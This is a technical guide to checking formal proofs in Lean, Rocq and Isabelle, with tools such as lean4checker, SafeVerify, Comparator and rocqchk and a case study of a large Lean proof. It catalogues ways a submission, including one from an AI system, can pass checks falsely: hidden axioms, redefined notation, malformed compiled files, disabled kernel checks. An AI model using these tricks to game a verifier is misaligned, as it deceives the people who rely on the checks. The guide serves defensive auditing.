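lean4checker works on the .olean files that Lean writes when it builds a project. The user runs `lake build`, then runs `lean4checker --fresh` on the module that contains the theorem. The tool reads the stored declarations, sends them to the kernel and reports an error if the kernel rejects one. With `--fresh`, it also replays everything the module imports. Without that flag, the user can choose which modules to check and trust the rest, such as Mathlib, which saves time.

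The Lean Language Reference recommends running lean4checker in a project's automatic builds to catch bugs in Lean's handling of declarations and to deter simple attacks, such as adding an unchecked theorem.

The axiom audit is still necessary after a replay, because the kernel accepts `sorryAx` like any other axiom. A replay also doesn't check whether a theorem's statement means what it appears to mean. In an example from Rute, a file makes Lean treat `+` on natural numbers as multiplication and then proves `1 + 0 = 0`. The proof is valid, since 1 × 0 is 0. It passes `lake build`, lean4checker and `#print axioms`, and even `#check` displays the statement as `1 + 0 = 0`.

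lean4checker trusts that the .olean files are well formed, so an attacker might get past it with a file that Lean would never have written. Someone also has to build the project first, which runs the submission's metaprograms. The manual warns that if those compromise the machine, no later check on it is meaningful.

### SafeVerify

SafeVerify takes two .olean files, one compiled from a trusted target file and one from the submission. The target can leave definitions and proofs for the submission to fill in:

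```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n
def half (n : Nat) : Nat := sorry
theorem half_double (n : Nat) : half (double n) = n := sorry
```

A July 2026 copy of the *SafeVerify* README on Reservoir describes the steps. The tool first replays both files through the kernel, using code adapted mostly from lean4checker, and runs its other tests on the replayed declarations. For each declaration in the target, the submission must contain one with the same name, kind and type. In this example, `double` must also keep its body, while `half` can have any body of the right type. Finally, the submission's definitions and theorems may depend only on the three standard axioms.

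These tests catch a missing theorem, which lean4checker alone does not catch. They also catch Rute's example, because the target's statement uses ordinary addition and the submission's statement uses multiplication.

The rule for unfinished definitions can allow more than the target's author intended. Suppose the target also contains this line:

```lean
def quarter (n : Nat) : Nat := half (half n)
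```

`quarter` has a complete body, but it calls `half` and so depends on `sorry`. SafeVerify therefore lets the submission replace that body too, so `quarter` could become a function that always returns zero. The README suggests rewriting such a definition to take the unfinished function as an input.

SafeVerify replays only the submitted file, not its imports, unless the user modifies the script, so an unchecked theorem in an imported file could get through. Like lean4checker, SafeVerify reads .olean files directly, and the user must compile the submission safely. According to its README, the axiom test uses the older `collect` function, so anyone using a recent Lean version should confirm that their copy still works.

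Some of its rules are for verified programs rather than mathematics. It rejects definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, because a function that runs forever could otherwise satisfy the required type. It does not check for the compiler annotations `implemented_by` and `extern`.

The maintainers of PutnamBench have used SafeVerify on some of the solutions submitted to their leaderboard, and a marketplace that pays bounties for theorems uses it too. SafeVerify has versions for several older Lean releases, from 4.9.0 to 4.20.0, which are useful for auditing published AI proofs.

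### Comparator

Lean FRO developed Comparator for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematics problems. The user supplies a challenge file, the submission, and a short configuration file that names the theorems to check and the permitted axioms. According to the README from July 2026, Comparator then goes through these steps:

1. It builds the challenge file in a *sandbox*, which restricts what a program can do on the computer. The build can read any file but can write only to the project's build directory and the system's device files.
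2. A separate program, lean4export, converts the compiled challenge to an export file, also in a sandbox.
3. Comparator builds and exports the submission in the same way.
4. It checks that every declaration used in the target statements is the same in both exports.
5. It checks that the submitted proofs use only permitted axioms.
6. It replays the submission through Lean's kernel, and through nanoda if the user has enabled it.

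If every step succeeds and the README's assumptions hold, each listed theorem has the same statement as in the challenge, uses no other axioms, and has a proof that the kernel accepts.

A challenge can also leave definitions blank, but its author must list each one by name. That avoids the problem with `quarter`, because a definition doesn't become replaceable just because it calls an unfinished one. The README still requires a separate review of every definition that a submission fills in, since an answer can simply restate the question.

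### Why Comparator exports the proof

An .olean file has the same layout as Lean's data in memory, so Lean can load it quickly by mapping it into memory and following its pointers, the addresses by which objects refer to one another. Lean doesn't rebuild the objects or check that each pointer leads to a real one. An attacker can therefore create a file with a pointer to the wrong place or a string with a false recorded length. The program that loads the file may then read or change memory it shouldn't, before the kernel has rejected anything.

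An export file contains instructions for building each object instead. In a simplified layout, the term `Nat.succ Nat.zero`, which is the number 1, looks like this:

```text
name 1:        "Nat"
name 2:        name 1, then "zero"
name 3:        name 1, then "succ"
expression 1:  the constant called name 2
expression 2:  the constant called name 3
expression 3:  expression 2 applied to expression 1
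```

The program that reads this creates every object itself. If the last line referred to expression 9, the program would stop with an error because no such expression exists. The format cannot express a bad memory address, and if each line may refer only to earlier lines, an expression can't contain itself.

lean4export does have to load the untrusted .olean file, which is why it runs in a sandbox. Even if a malformed file took control of it, it could only write a different export, and that export would still have to pass the comparison and the kernel.

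Exporting removes malformed objects, but the export file can still contain a false proof with an ill-typed term, as the Collatz "disproof" showed. The kernel has to reject that term.

### A second kernel

Bailey's nanoda reads the same export files. If Comparator uses both kernels, a false proof has to get past both, so the user needs only one of them to be correct. According to the manual, Comparator supports no other external checker, but users can run others by hand, and the manual recommends the Lean Kernel Arena as a place to find them. The Arena's test results show which checker versions wrongly accept a known false proof, which helps users choose one.

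### What each check catches

The table assumes the default permitted list and an axiom audit that runs outside the submitted file. For lean4checker, it assumes the `--fresh` option.

| Fault | Axiom audit | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proof, custom axiom or native computation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Look-alike axiom name | If a program compares the names | No | Yes | Yes |
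| Permitted name on a different axiom | No | No | No | Probably |
| Theorem missing from the environment | If a missing name counts as a failure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Theorem the kernel never checked | No | Yes | Only in the submitted file | Yes |
| Malformed .olean file | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kernel bug that survives export | No | No | No | If a second checker lacks the bug |
| Statement that differs from the trusted one | No | No | Yes, if the imports are trustworthy | Yes |
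| Harmful code that runs during the build | No | No | No | If the sandbox holds |
| Mistake in the trusted statement | No | No | No | No |

lean4checker catches only one of these faults, but the axiom audit misses that one, so they work well together for a project whose authors are honest. They don't need a separate trusted statement. For a submission from a stranger or an unreviewed AI system, the later rows matter more, and only Comparator covers most of them.

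### What Comparator still trusts

The manual lists the assumptions that remain after a proof passes Comparator:

- Lean's logic is sound.
- Comparator's own code, which connects the steps, is correct.
- The sandbox is secure.
- No bug affects all the kernels used at the same time.
- The challenge file states the intended theorem, without human error or misleading presentation.

A user can address most of these. Running more checkers makes a shared bug less likely, and people can read the challenge file and the definitions it uses. Comparator's README also explains how to avoid relying on the sandbox during the build by having someone else compile the submission on another machine. Comparator will then use the compiled files without rebuilding them.

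The README also sets conditions for running Comparator. The user must trust the project's build settings and everything the challenge file imports. They must not run Comparator from an administrator's account or have compiled the submission on that machine beforehand. An auditor who opens the submission in Lean's editor before running Comparator breaks the last condition. The submission's code could have altered the challenge file, and Comparator would then confirm a match with the wrong statement.

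Downloading compiled copies of Mathlib instead of building it is acceptable if the user trusts the source. If someone has tampered with those copies, a definition in the challenge may not mean what the auditor thinks.

### Time and set-up

lean4checker is the simplest to set up, because a project that uses the `lean-action` tool for automatic builds on GitHub can turn it on with one setting. SafeVerify needs a target file and a command for each submission. Comparator needs a Linux system that supports its sandbox program, landrun, and a version of lean4export that is compatible with the project's version of Lean. Users who want nanoda have to compile it separately. The recommended command also contains a workaround for a weakness in landrun, which the README expects Linux 7.1 to fix. Someone also has to write and review the challenge file, which can take longer than the rest for a theorem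 that needs new definitions.

Replay time grows with the size of the library. In Rute's 2025 discussion, Bailey argued that a full replay suits parts of a paper or a high-profile claim, but not an AI training loop or a website that grades programming exercises. SafeVerify's developer replied that a model trained with a weak check may keep producing false proofs after its release.

Lean's leaderboard of hard formalization problems, lean-eval, now uses Comparator to verify solutions automatically, so automatic grading with Comparator is practical in at least one setting. For training, a reasonable compromise is to run a faster check on each attempt, and to run Comparator on a sample of the accepted proofs and on every proof that counts towards a published score.

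### The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines of code and no human has read all of it, so confidence in it depends heavily on mechanical checks.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, endorsed by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct." According to Mint, they used Lean's official kernel, the checkers con-leche and con-ron, and third-party tools written in other programming languages. They checked an export of the proof so that malicious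 code in the source files could not interfere. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* adds that dozens of people built the library without errors and obtained the same proof file.

The joint statement also says that con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This is a stronger guarantee than ordinary testing gives, but it depends on the logic used for those formal proofs.

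Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof described as verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies them to this one:

| Buzzard's question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the statement correct? | The proof uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which Alpöge did not write |
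| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Comparator confirmed the match |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several kernels accepted it, and it uses only the three standard axioms |

An axiom audit helps with only the last of these answers. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge's announcement, which says that he and Claude formalized the arguments "without assumptions". The axiom list supports that claim as far as axioms are concerned, and the comparison with Mathlib's statement rules out an extra hypothesis.

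Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a separate log of his own checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. A rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the export file, which is more than 61.5 billion bytes. This makes it very unlikely that someone tampered with the published file or that the result depended on one person's computer.

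ENTER.CO also says that nanoda has a formal proof of its soundness, but Mint attributes such proofs only to con-leche and con-ron. Mint's account is more plausible, because versions of nanoda had accepted two false proofs a few months earlier.

Rechecking even a very large proof can be quick. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that in Sutherland's tests, nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche a little over 3. Xataka reports that nanoda used 80 threads, so the same work could take up to about 37 hours on a single thread. lean4lean also accepted every module, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation steps.

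Some checks took much longer, and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two were still unfinished on November 22: the official kernel's recheck of the full export and an end-to-end check. The official kernel had already accepted each module separately, but checking modules one at a time relies on Lean loading the imported modules correctly. A single run over the export avoids that assumption, so it was still worth completing.

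On November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues released a version of Alpöge's proof with about 76,000 lines, 99.6% shorter than the original. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the shorter version keeps the five main statements and passed independent checks. It also reports that by early December nobody had documented a fundamental error in Alpöge's proof.

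Axiom Math then announced an extension of the result to the zeta functions of certain number systems. An independent check confirmed that the extension compiles and uses exactly three outside results, which Axiom Math openly declares as axioms. The proof would fail an audit that uses the default list of permitted axioms. Before accepting it, mathematicians still have to confirm that each axiom matches the published theorem it cites.

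## Print Assumptions in Rocq

In Rocq, called Coq before version 9.0, the command `Print Assumptions` displays the axioms, parameters and variables that a theorem or definition depends on, according to the *Commands* chapter of the Coq reference manual. Lean's report gives only the names of axioms, but Rocq also prints their types. The type shows what an axiom states, which makes it easier to compare a declared axiom with the theorem it cites.

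### A report with one gap and one library axiom

This file leaves a lemma unfinished and uses an axiom from the standard library:

```coq
From Stdlib Require Import Classical.

Lemma add_swap : forall n m : nat, n + m = m + n.
Admitted.

Theorem swap_or_not : forall (n m : nat) (P : Prop),
  n + m = m + n /\ (P \/ ~ P).
Proof.
  intros n m P. split.
  - apply add_swap.
  - apply classic.
Qed.

Print Assumptions swap_or_not.
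```

`Admitted` abandons the proof but keeps the statement, and `classic` is the library's axiom of excluded middle. The last command should print these lines, possibly in a different order:

```text
Axioms:
classic : forall P : Prop, P \/ ~ P
add_swap : forall n m : nat, n + m = m + n
```

For a theorem that depends on no assumptions, Rocq prints "Closed under the global context".

Rocq stores an admitted lemma as an axiom under the lemma's own name, with no shared marker like Lean's `sorryAx`, so the report shows which lemma is unfinished. In Lean, finding that out takes a further search. But Rocq reports admitted lemmas and deliberate assumptions in the same form, as in the two lines above. An audit script therefore can't detect unfinished proofs by looking for a single name and needs a list of permitted axioms.

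Three related commands print more than `Print Assumptions` does. `Print Opaque Dependencies` adds the theorems whose proofs the kernel never unfolds, `Print Transparent Dependencies` adds the definitions it can unfold, and `Print All Dependencies` adds both. Lean users have had to write their own scripts to list these dependencies.

### How Rocq finds the assumptions

Coq's *assumptions.ml*, the source file behind the command in version 8.16.1, contains a graph search similar to Lean's. In outline:

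```text
visit(name):
    if name is already in the graph, stop here
    fetch its body, even if the body is opaque or sealed
    if there is no body, record name with no contents
    otherwise visit every name in the body,
        and record which names the body uses
```

The result is a dependency graph that maps each name to the names its body uses. Rocq then lists every name in the graph that has no body. An inductive type has no body in this sense, so Rocq searches the types of its parameters and constructors instead.

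Most Rocq proofs end with `Qed`, which makes them opaque. The search still has to fetch them, which can be very resource-intensive, according to a comment in the source. Rocq's *Module Assumptions*, the developers' documentation for version 9.2.0, calls fetching them "bypassing kernel opacity".

Modules create a second obstacle. A Rocq author can seal a module behind an interface, as here:

```coq
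Module Type HAS_START.
  Parameter start : nat.
End HAS_START.

Module Counter : HAS_START.
  Definition start := 0.
End Counter.
```

Outside the module, the environment holds `Counter.start` with a type but no value, just as it would an axiom. To avoid wrongly reporting it as one, `Print Assumptions` looks up the implementation and finds `0`. If the author has only declared that such a module exists, there is no implementation, and `start` counts as an axiom.

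Rocq has built-in operations on machine integers, which the kernel computes directly. These operations have no body, so version 8.16.1 lists them among the axioms, even though they are neither gaps in the proof nor deliberate assumptions. An auditor who sees one has to trust the kernel's arithmetic, much as a Lean user has to trust GMP, which `#print axioms` doesn't list.

If a proof derives its conclusion directly from an axiom of type `False`, the search also records which declaration did this and what it proved. An author who uses one such axiom to postpone forty cases can then find all of them.

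In version 8.16.1, the search covers a theorem's proof but not its statement or the types of axioms. In a Rocq version of the earlier rain example, the theorem `damp_now` has the statement `Damp` and the proof `it_rains`. Coq 8.16.1 would list only `it_rains : Rain`, while Lean would also list `Rain`. According to Rocq's changelog, `Print Assumptions` also searches the types of axioms starting with version 9.2.0, which Rocq's *All Releases* dates to March 27, 2026. Lean fixed the same omission in 4.22.0.

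The changelog doesn't mention a similar change for the statements of theorems. The command has accepted several names since Rocq 9.2, so an auditor can cover a theorem's statement by also naming the definitions it uses. The command returns one combined list, which doesn't show which name each axiom came from.

### Why Rocq has no standard trio

Rocq's own logic is constructive. The standard library offers stronger principles as axioms in separate files, and authors import the ones they need. These are among the most common:

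| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `functional_extensionality_dep` | Treating functions as equal if they agree on every input |
| `classic` | Excluded middle |
| `proof_irrelevance` | Treating any two proofs of a proposition as equal |
| `eq_rect_eq` | Ignoring a conversion along a proof that something equals itself |
| `constructive_indefinite_description` | Choosing an object from a proof that one exists |

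Some of these assumptions are built into Lean's kernel, so Lean's reports don't list them. Proof irrelevance is one example, and in Rocq's ordinary `Prop` it requires an axiom. The same argument can therefore have a longer report in Rocq even though it assumes no more.

No single list of permitted axioms would suit everyone, because different Rocq users want axioms that contradict each other. Researchers in homotopy type theory assume *univalence*, which makes equivalent types equal. The type `bool` is equivalent to itself in two ways, one that leaves `true` and `false` alone and one that swaps them. Univalence turns the swap into a proof that `bool` equals `bool`, and converting `true` along that proof gives `false`. The axiom `eq_rect_eq` implies that converting along such a proof changes nothing, so `true` would equal `false`. Either axiom is acceptable alone, but a list that permits both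 would allow a proof of any statement.

An auditor therefore has to start from a project's published list of axioms and judge whether they are consistent together. For courses and competitions, the organizers can set the list in advance.

### Declarations with a check switched off

Rocq lets users turn off three of the kernel's checks. *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)* (SimonBoulier, 2019) added commands for this to version 8.11, such as `Unset Guard Checking`. Users can also turn off a check for a particular declaration by attaching an attribute such as `bypass_check(guard)` (Coq, *Specification language*).

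| Check | What it rejects | Why the logic needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Recursive functions that might never finish | A function that calls itself forever could have the type `False` |
| Positivity | Inductive types with a constructor that takes a function from the type itself | Such a type allows endless computation without a recursive function |
| Universes | Types that contain themselves, directly or indirectly | They lead to a relative of the paradox about the set of all sets |

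Authors have honest reasons to use these switches. The guard check accepts only certain forms of recursion, so it rejects some functions that terminate. An author may want to finish the rest of a development before rewriting such a function.

Rocq stores these settings with each declaration. If `Print Assumptions` reaches a declaration accepted with a check off, it adds an entry under "Axioms" that names the declaration and the missing check. Turning the check back on later in the file doesn't remove the entry. This is the main difference from Lean, whose axiom report doesn't show that `debug.skipKernelTC` was used. Rocq's switches also disable only particular restrictions, not the whole type check.

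Rocq reports one optional feature in the same way. It can build in *uniqueness of identity proofs* (UIP), the principle that any two proofs of the same equality are equal. Coq's *bug_16219.out*, the expected output of a test, contains this report:

```text
Axioms:
seq relies on definitional UIP.
```

Here `seq` is not an axiom, and the entry has no colon or type. An audit script that expects every line to have the form `name : type` could skip this entry and pass the theorem.

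### Settings that change the whole theory

Other settings apply to a whole session. The option `-impredicative-set` allows a type in `Set`, Rocq's sort of ordinary data types, to quantify over all the types in `Set`, including itself. Rocq's manual warns that this is inconsistent with some standard classical axioms, such as the functional axiom of choice. `-type-in-type` removes the universe hierarchy, and the manual states that this makes the logic inconsistent. Users can also allow *rewrite rules*, which let them add their own computation steps to the kernel's.

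In version 8.16.1, the search for assumptions collects nothing about impredicative `Set`, so any line about it must come from the session where someone runs the command. In OCaml's *package coq-serapi*, the code that prints assumption reports for SerAPI, a tool that passes Rocq's data to other programs, reads this setting and `-type-in-type` from the current environment. A warning about `Set` in such a report therefore doesn't mean that the theorem needs the setting.

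This may be changing. According to Rocq's *Assumptions*, the developers' documentation for version 9.3, the search returns a separate value called `theory_assumptions` along with the axioms. gares (2026) announced a release candidate for 9.3 on July 24. Until the new behaviour is clear, it is safer to check these settings in the summary printed by `rocqchk`, the separate checker described below.

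### Axioms that don't exist

`Print Assumptions` has sometimes listed axioms that nobody declared. Coq issue 8416, *Print Assumptions spuriously reports axioms from module types defined in another file* (2018), describes one such case. A user put some definitions in one file and ran the command on them twice from another. Coq 8.8.1 reported an axiom the first time and none the second, while 8.8.0 had correctly reported none either time. The user had noticed the problem in developments based on Mathematical Components, a large library, where it produced many false entries.

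The issue's title gives module types, which are interfaces like `HAS_START` above, as the cause. A parameter in an interface looks like an axiom until the search finds its implementation, so when the search fails, `Print Assumptions` wrongly reports the parameter as an axiom. Later that month, developers merged changes that refer to the issue.

A false alarm of this kind can't turn a failed audit into a pass, but people who see dozens of spurious entries in every report may stop reading the reports or add the names to their permitted list. If one of those names later belongs to a real axiom, the audit will accept it.

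### Builds that skip proofs

To save time, Rocq can compile a file with the option `-vos`, which skips every opaque proof and writes a `.vos` file that contains mainly definitions and statements. With `-vok`, it checks all the proofs in one file but loads the `.vos` versions of the files it imports. A build system can then check many files in parallel, without first checking the proofs in their imports.

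An assumption report in such a build has to cope with theorems whose proofs are missing. ppedrot (2021), in *Handle delayed opaque proofs in Print Assumptions*, fixed a bug in how the command handled them, for version 8.14. Coq's developers later added a test for a related bug. In Coq's *bug_16411.v*, a file compiled with `-vok` imports two declarations, `foo` and `bar`, and asks for the assumptions of each. Coq's *bug_16411.out* gives the expected answers:

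| Query | Listed under "Axioms" |
|---|---|
| `Print Assumptions foo` | `foo : nat` |
| `Print Assumptions bar` | `axiom : nat` |

`foo` appears as its own axiom because its body is missing. The report for `bar` reaches an axiom called `axiom`.

In a build like this, each entry is either a real axiom or a declaration whose proof Rocq didn't load. The report omits any axioms that the missing proof uses, as Lean's old search would have done in a module. If Rocq reports "Closed under the global context", the search reached no declarations with missing proofs, since it would have listed them.

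Even that result isn't final. The manual restricts these builds to development, partly because Rocq collects fewer universe constraints when it skips proofs. It tells users to compile ordinary .vo files in the end, and an auditor should run `Print Assumptions` on those.

### Rechecking compiled files with rocqchk

`rocqchk` is a separate program that type-checks compiled libraries again, as lean4checker does for Lean. It takes one or more `.vo` files and also checks every library they depend on. It exits with code zero if it finds no error. It doesn't run the tactics or plugins that produced the files, so those tactics and plugins can't interfere with the check.

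With the option `-o`, it also prints a summary. Rocq's *check_stat.ml*, from version 9.0.0, shows the headings. If there is nothing to report, the output looks like this, apart from some blank lines:

```text
CONTEXT SUMMARY
===============
* Theory: Set is predicative
* Theory: Rewrite rules are not allowed
* Axioms: <none>
* Constants/Inductives relying on type-in-type: <none>
* Constants/Inductives relying on unsafe (co)fixpoints: <none>
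* Inductives whose positivity is assumed: <none>
```

If someone has allowed rewrite rules, the second line instead warns that they might break consistency.

The summary is essential because a successful exit code doesn't mean that every check was on. While reviewing SimonBoulier's 2019 change, another developer found that tests failed because the checker ignored the settings stored with each declaration. SimonBoulier then made the checker follow those settings, and it still does in the source for Rocq 9.2.0. If an author compiled a function with the guard check off, `rocqchk` skips that check for the function too. It can therefore accept a library with a non-terminating "proof" of `False`, and the problem shows up only in the summary.

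The `rocqchk` summary often lists more axioms than `Print Assumptions` does. Palmskog (2023), in *make validate axioms*, compiled a file that only imported `Program.Equality`, and the checker reported the axiom `eq_rect_eq`, which some proofs in that library use. Palmskog wanted a report on his own projects' code alone, and Gaëtan Gilbert suggested the option `-norec`, which checks a module without checking its dependencies. The axiom still appeared, because `rocqchk` has to load the dependencies even when it doesn't check them, and the summary covers everything it has loaded. Matthieu Sozeau replied that Palmskog probably wanted a query about a particular declaration, like `Print Assumptions`.

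| | `Print Assumptions` | `rocqchk -o` |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | What the named declarations depend on | Everything in the libraries it loads |
| Type-checks the proofs again | No | Yes, except in libraries the user exempts |
| Shows for each axiom | Name and type | Full name |
| Reports definitional UIP | Yes (8.16.1) | No (9.0.0) |

An auditor can run `rocqchk` to confirm that the stored proofs are valid and `Print Assumptions` to find out which axioms the main theorem needs. Exempting a large library from checking saves time, but the manual points out that an attacker could replace the compiled file between a run that checks the library and a later run that exempts it.

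### Blind spots shared with Lean

Rocq's report covers some hypotheses, but only temporarily. Authors can declare assumptions for a *section*, a stretch of a file that shares them:

```coq
Section Weather.
  Variable rain : Prop.
  Hypothesis it_rains : rain.
  Theorem wet : rain.
  Proof. exact it_rains. Qed.
  Print Assumptions wet.
End Weather.

Print Assumptions wet.
```

The first query lists `it_rains`. When the section ends, Rocq adds the assumptions to the theorem's statement, which becomes `forall rain : Prop, rain -> rain`. The second query then reports that the theorem is closed. As in Lean, an auditor has to read the statement to find the hypotheses.

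Rocq protects better against look-alike names, because an axiom with a familiar name and the type `False` appears as `name : False`. But, as in Lean, the submission can change how a type is displayed. Short names can also mislead. In the manual's example, a compiled library attaches the short name `False` to the true proposition, so `False` appears to have a proof. `rocqchk` guarantees that the real `False`, whose full name is `Corelib.Init.Logic.False`, has no proof. Since version 9.2, the flag `Printing Fully Qualified` makes Rocq print full names everywhere.

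The entries for disabled checks are reliable only if Rocq stored the settings correctly. The manual warns that compiled files may be incorrect because plugins can add tactics to Rocq. A faulty declaration stored by a plugin might not appear in the report, as with Lean's unchecked theorems, so an auditor needs `rocqchk` to find it.

Kernel bugs don't appear in the output of `Print Assumptions` either. Version 9.1, released in September 2025, fixed several errors in the guard check that made Rocq inconsistent. Before that, Rocq would have accepted a false proof that exploited one of these errors, even with the guard check on. `rocqchk` might have missed the false proof too, because it shares some code with the kernel.

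Rocq's report shows less about compiled computation than Lean's. The tactics `vm_compute` and `native_compute` evaluate long calculations with Rocq's virtual machine or with native machine code, and they leave a marker in the proof term that makes the kernel do the same. In version 8.16.1, the search for assumptions ignores this marker. A theorem proved with `native_compute` can therefore be reported as "closed under the global context", whereas `native_decide` in Lean always adds an axiom. An auditor who doesn't want to trust the compiler can search the source for these tactics, but may miss calls made inside a library tactic. Rechecking with `rocqchk` should also help. SimonBoulier first made the checker use compiled evaluation, but changed this after a reviewer objected that it should use neither method. The checker therefore has to repeat the calculation by ordinary reduction, which can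 take much longer.

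## Oracles and axioms in Isabelle

`#print axioms` and `Print Assumptions` search a stored proof, but Isabelle normally doesn't keep one. Its `thm_oracles` command instead displays what the kernel recorded while the proof ran. This record covers unfinished proofs and results from outside programs, but not the axioms an author declares.

### Theorems as a protected type

Isabelle, which Lawrence Paulson introduced in 1986, has a small base logic called Pure for describing other logics. Most users work in Isabelle/HOL, which adds classical higher-order logic.

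Isabelle's kernel and proof tools are written in Standard ML, a programming language with strict types. A theorem is a value of type `thm`. Programs can store such values and pass them around, but only the kernel's functions can create one. An old draft of Isabelle's implementation manual gives the types of several of these functions, including:

```text
Thm.implies_intr : cterm -> thm -> thm
Thm.implies_elim : thm -> thm -> thm
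```

A `cterm` is a term that the kernel has already type-checked. `Thm.implies_elim` takes the theorems "A implies B" and A, and returns the theorem B. If the second theorem doesn't match the premise of the first, it raises an error. Tactics have to build theorems by calling functions like these, so a faulty tactic may fail or prove something useless, but it can't make a false theorem. The design comes from LCF, a proof assistant of the 1970s.

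Lean's kernel checks a finished proof term, while Isabelle's kernel checks each step as it happens and by default doesn't keep a full proof term. This saves a lot of memory, but it leaves nothing for a tool like lean4checker to replay. An auditor who wants to recheck a result normally rebuilds it from source, which runs all the tactics again. Isabelle can also record full proof terms on request, but this takes considerably more time and memory. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021) formalizes the base logic and presents a checker for these terms.

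The type `thm` protects against mistakes better than against sabotage. Isabelle's source files, called theories, can contain ML code that runs in the same process as the kernel. *The Isabelle/Isar Reference Manual* (Wenzel, 2025) describes one command for such code that changes the ML process irreversibly. As in Lean, an auditor shouldn't run a stranger's files in the process that decides whether to accept the proof.

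### Oracles

An *oracle* is a function that creates theorems without proving them. Authors use oracles to import results from outside programs, such as model checkers and computer algebra systems. Isabelle checks that the resulting proposition is well formed, but not that it is true.

The manual compares an oracle to an infinite set of axioms, because one oracle can assert any number of statements. An example that comes with Isabelle takes an even number and returns a theorem with that many copies of `P` joined by "if and only if":

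```text
P ⟷ P ⟷ P ⟷ P
```

This is true for any `P`, as long as the number of copies is even. With three copies, the formula is equivalent to `P` itself. If a bug allowed the oracle to produce the formula with three copies, Isabelle would accept it as a theorem, and every proposition would follow from it.

Wenzel also warns that even a correct outside program may use a slightly different logic from Isabelle's, and an error in translating between the two can then produce a false theorem.

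Some of Isabelle's own proof methods use oracles, including `eval`, which compiles a statement to ML code and runs it, much as `native_decide` does in Lean. A proof by `eval` depends on the ML compiler and its arithmetic. In December 2025, a release candidate of Isabelle2025-1 fixed a problem in the compiler's right-shift operation on whole numbers. In *Release Candidates for Isabelle2026*, Makarius [Wenzel] (2026) calls the problem serious and notes that it affects code generated from Isabelle/HOL. A proof by `eval` could therefore have relied on a wrong answer.

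### What thm_oracles prints

When an oracle creates a theorem, the kernel records this in the theorem's *derivation*, the information it keeps about where the theorem came from. Theorems that use this one inherit the dependency. `thm_oracles` follows all direct and indirect dependencies and lists the oracles it finds.

Here is the example from the Rocq section in Isabelle:

```isabelle
lemma add_swap: "n + m = m + (n::nat)"
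  sorry

theorem swap_or_not: "n + m = m + (n::nat) ∧ (P ∨ ¬ P)"
  using add_swap by blast

thm_oracles swap_or_not
```

Isabelle's `sorry` calls an oracle named `skip_proof`, so the report on `swap_or_not` lists `skip_proof`. Like `sorryAx` in Lean, this name doesn't identify the unfinished lemma. The report omits excluded middle, which Rocq lists as `classic`, because it is part of the logic that every Isabelle/HOL theory starts from.

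The record also covers dependencies that an author never writes down. If an author uses `sorry` to prove that a type belongs to a type class, a later theorem may rely on that proof without naming it. According to the manual, the derivation includes this type-class reasoning.

Authors can also abandon a proof with `oops`, which creates no theorem. Nothing can depend on the abandoned statement, so an auditor can ignore it.

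By default, Isabelle allows `sorry` in the editor but rejects it when building a project with `isabelle build`. The build check failed in Isabelle2025-1, released in December 2025. *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2026) attributes the failure to a confusion of options. The option `show_results` was on by default, so Isabelle treated the commands in a build as interactive and accepted `sorry`. Isabelle2025-2 fixed this in January 2026. An auditor who has only a successful build from Isabelle2025-1 should repeat it with the newer version or run `thm_oracles` on the main theorems.

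The Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed online collection of Isabelle developments, bans `sorry` in its submission rules (*Entry Submission*). The rules also ban `smt_oracle`, a setting under which Isabelle accepts an external solver's result without reconstructing the proof. An automatic checker looks for most violations. The rules don't mention other oracles or author-declared axioms, so the referees have to judge those.

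### Axioms that the report leaves out

Isabelle authors declare axioms with the command `axiomatization`. Here is a false one:

```isabelle
axiomatization where two_is_five: "(2::nat) = 5"

theorem anything: "P"
  using two_is_five by simp

thm_oracles anything
```

The theorem states that every proposition holds, yet `thm_oracles` should list no oracles for it. The manual doesn't discuss this case, but it defines `thm_oracles` as a command that displays oracles and treats `axiomatization` as a separate mechanism. The draft implementation manual also lists separate kernel functions for fetching an axiom and calling an oracle. Auditors can check this in their own version by running these lines in a scratch file.

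The theorem's type doesn't reveal the axiom either. As Isabelle's *Theorems and Forward Proof* (2010) explains, axioms and proved theorems both have type `thm`.

There are three ways to find declared axioms:

- Search the source of the project and everything it imports for `axiomatization`. This is quick, but it misses an axiom that ML code adds directly.
- List the axioms in the theory, for instance with the command `print_theory`. This includes axioms added by ML code, but they appear among a very large number of definitions.
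- Rebuild the project with full proof terms and search the term for the main theorem. This is the only one of the three that shows which axioms the theorem uses, and it is by far the slowest.

Using the first method and reading any ML code is a reasonable start for most projects. A project that declares no axioms of its own needs no further search.

Authors who need assumptions can avoid `axiomatization` by using a *locale*, a named context with its own variables and assumptions. When Isabelle exports a theorem from the locale, it adds the assumptions to the theorem as hypotheses. Isabelle collects these assumptions in a predicate whose name can end in `_axioms`, which may confuse an auditor searching for axioms.

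An axiom about a new type also makes the whole theory inconsistent if it implies that the type is empty, because higher-order logic assumes that every type has at least one element. This is true even if the author never uses the type again.

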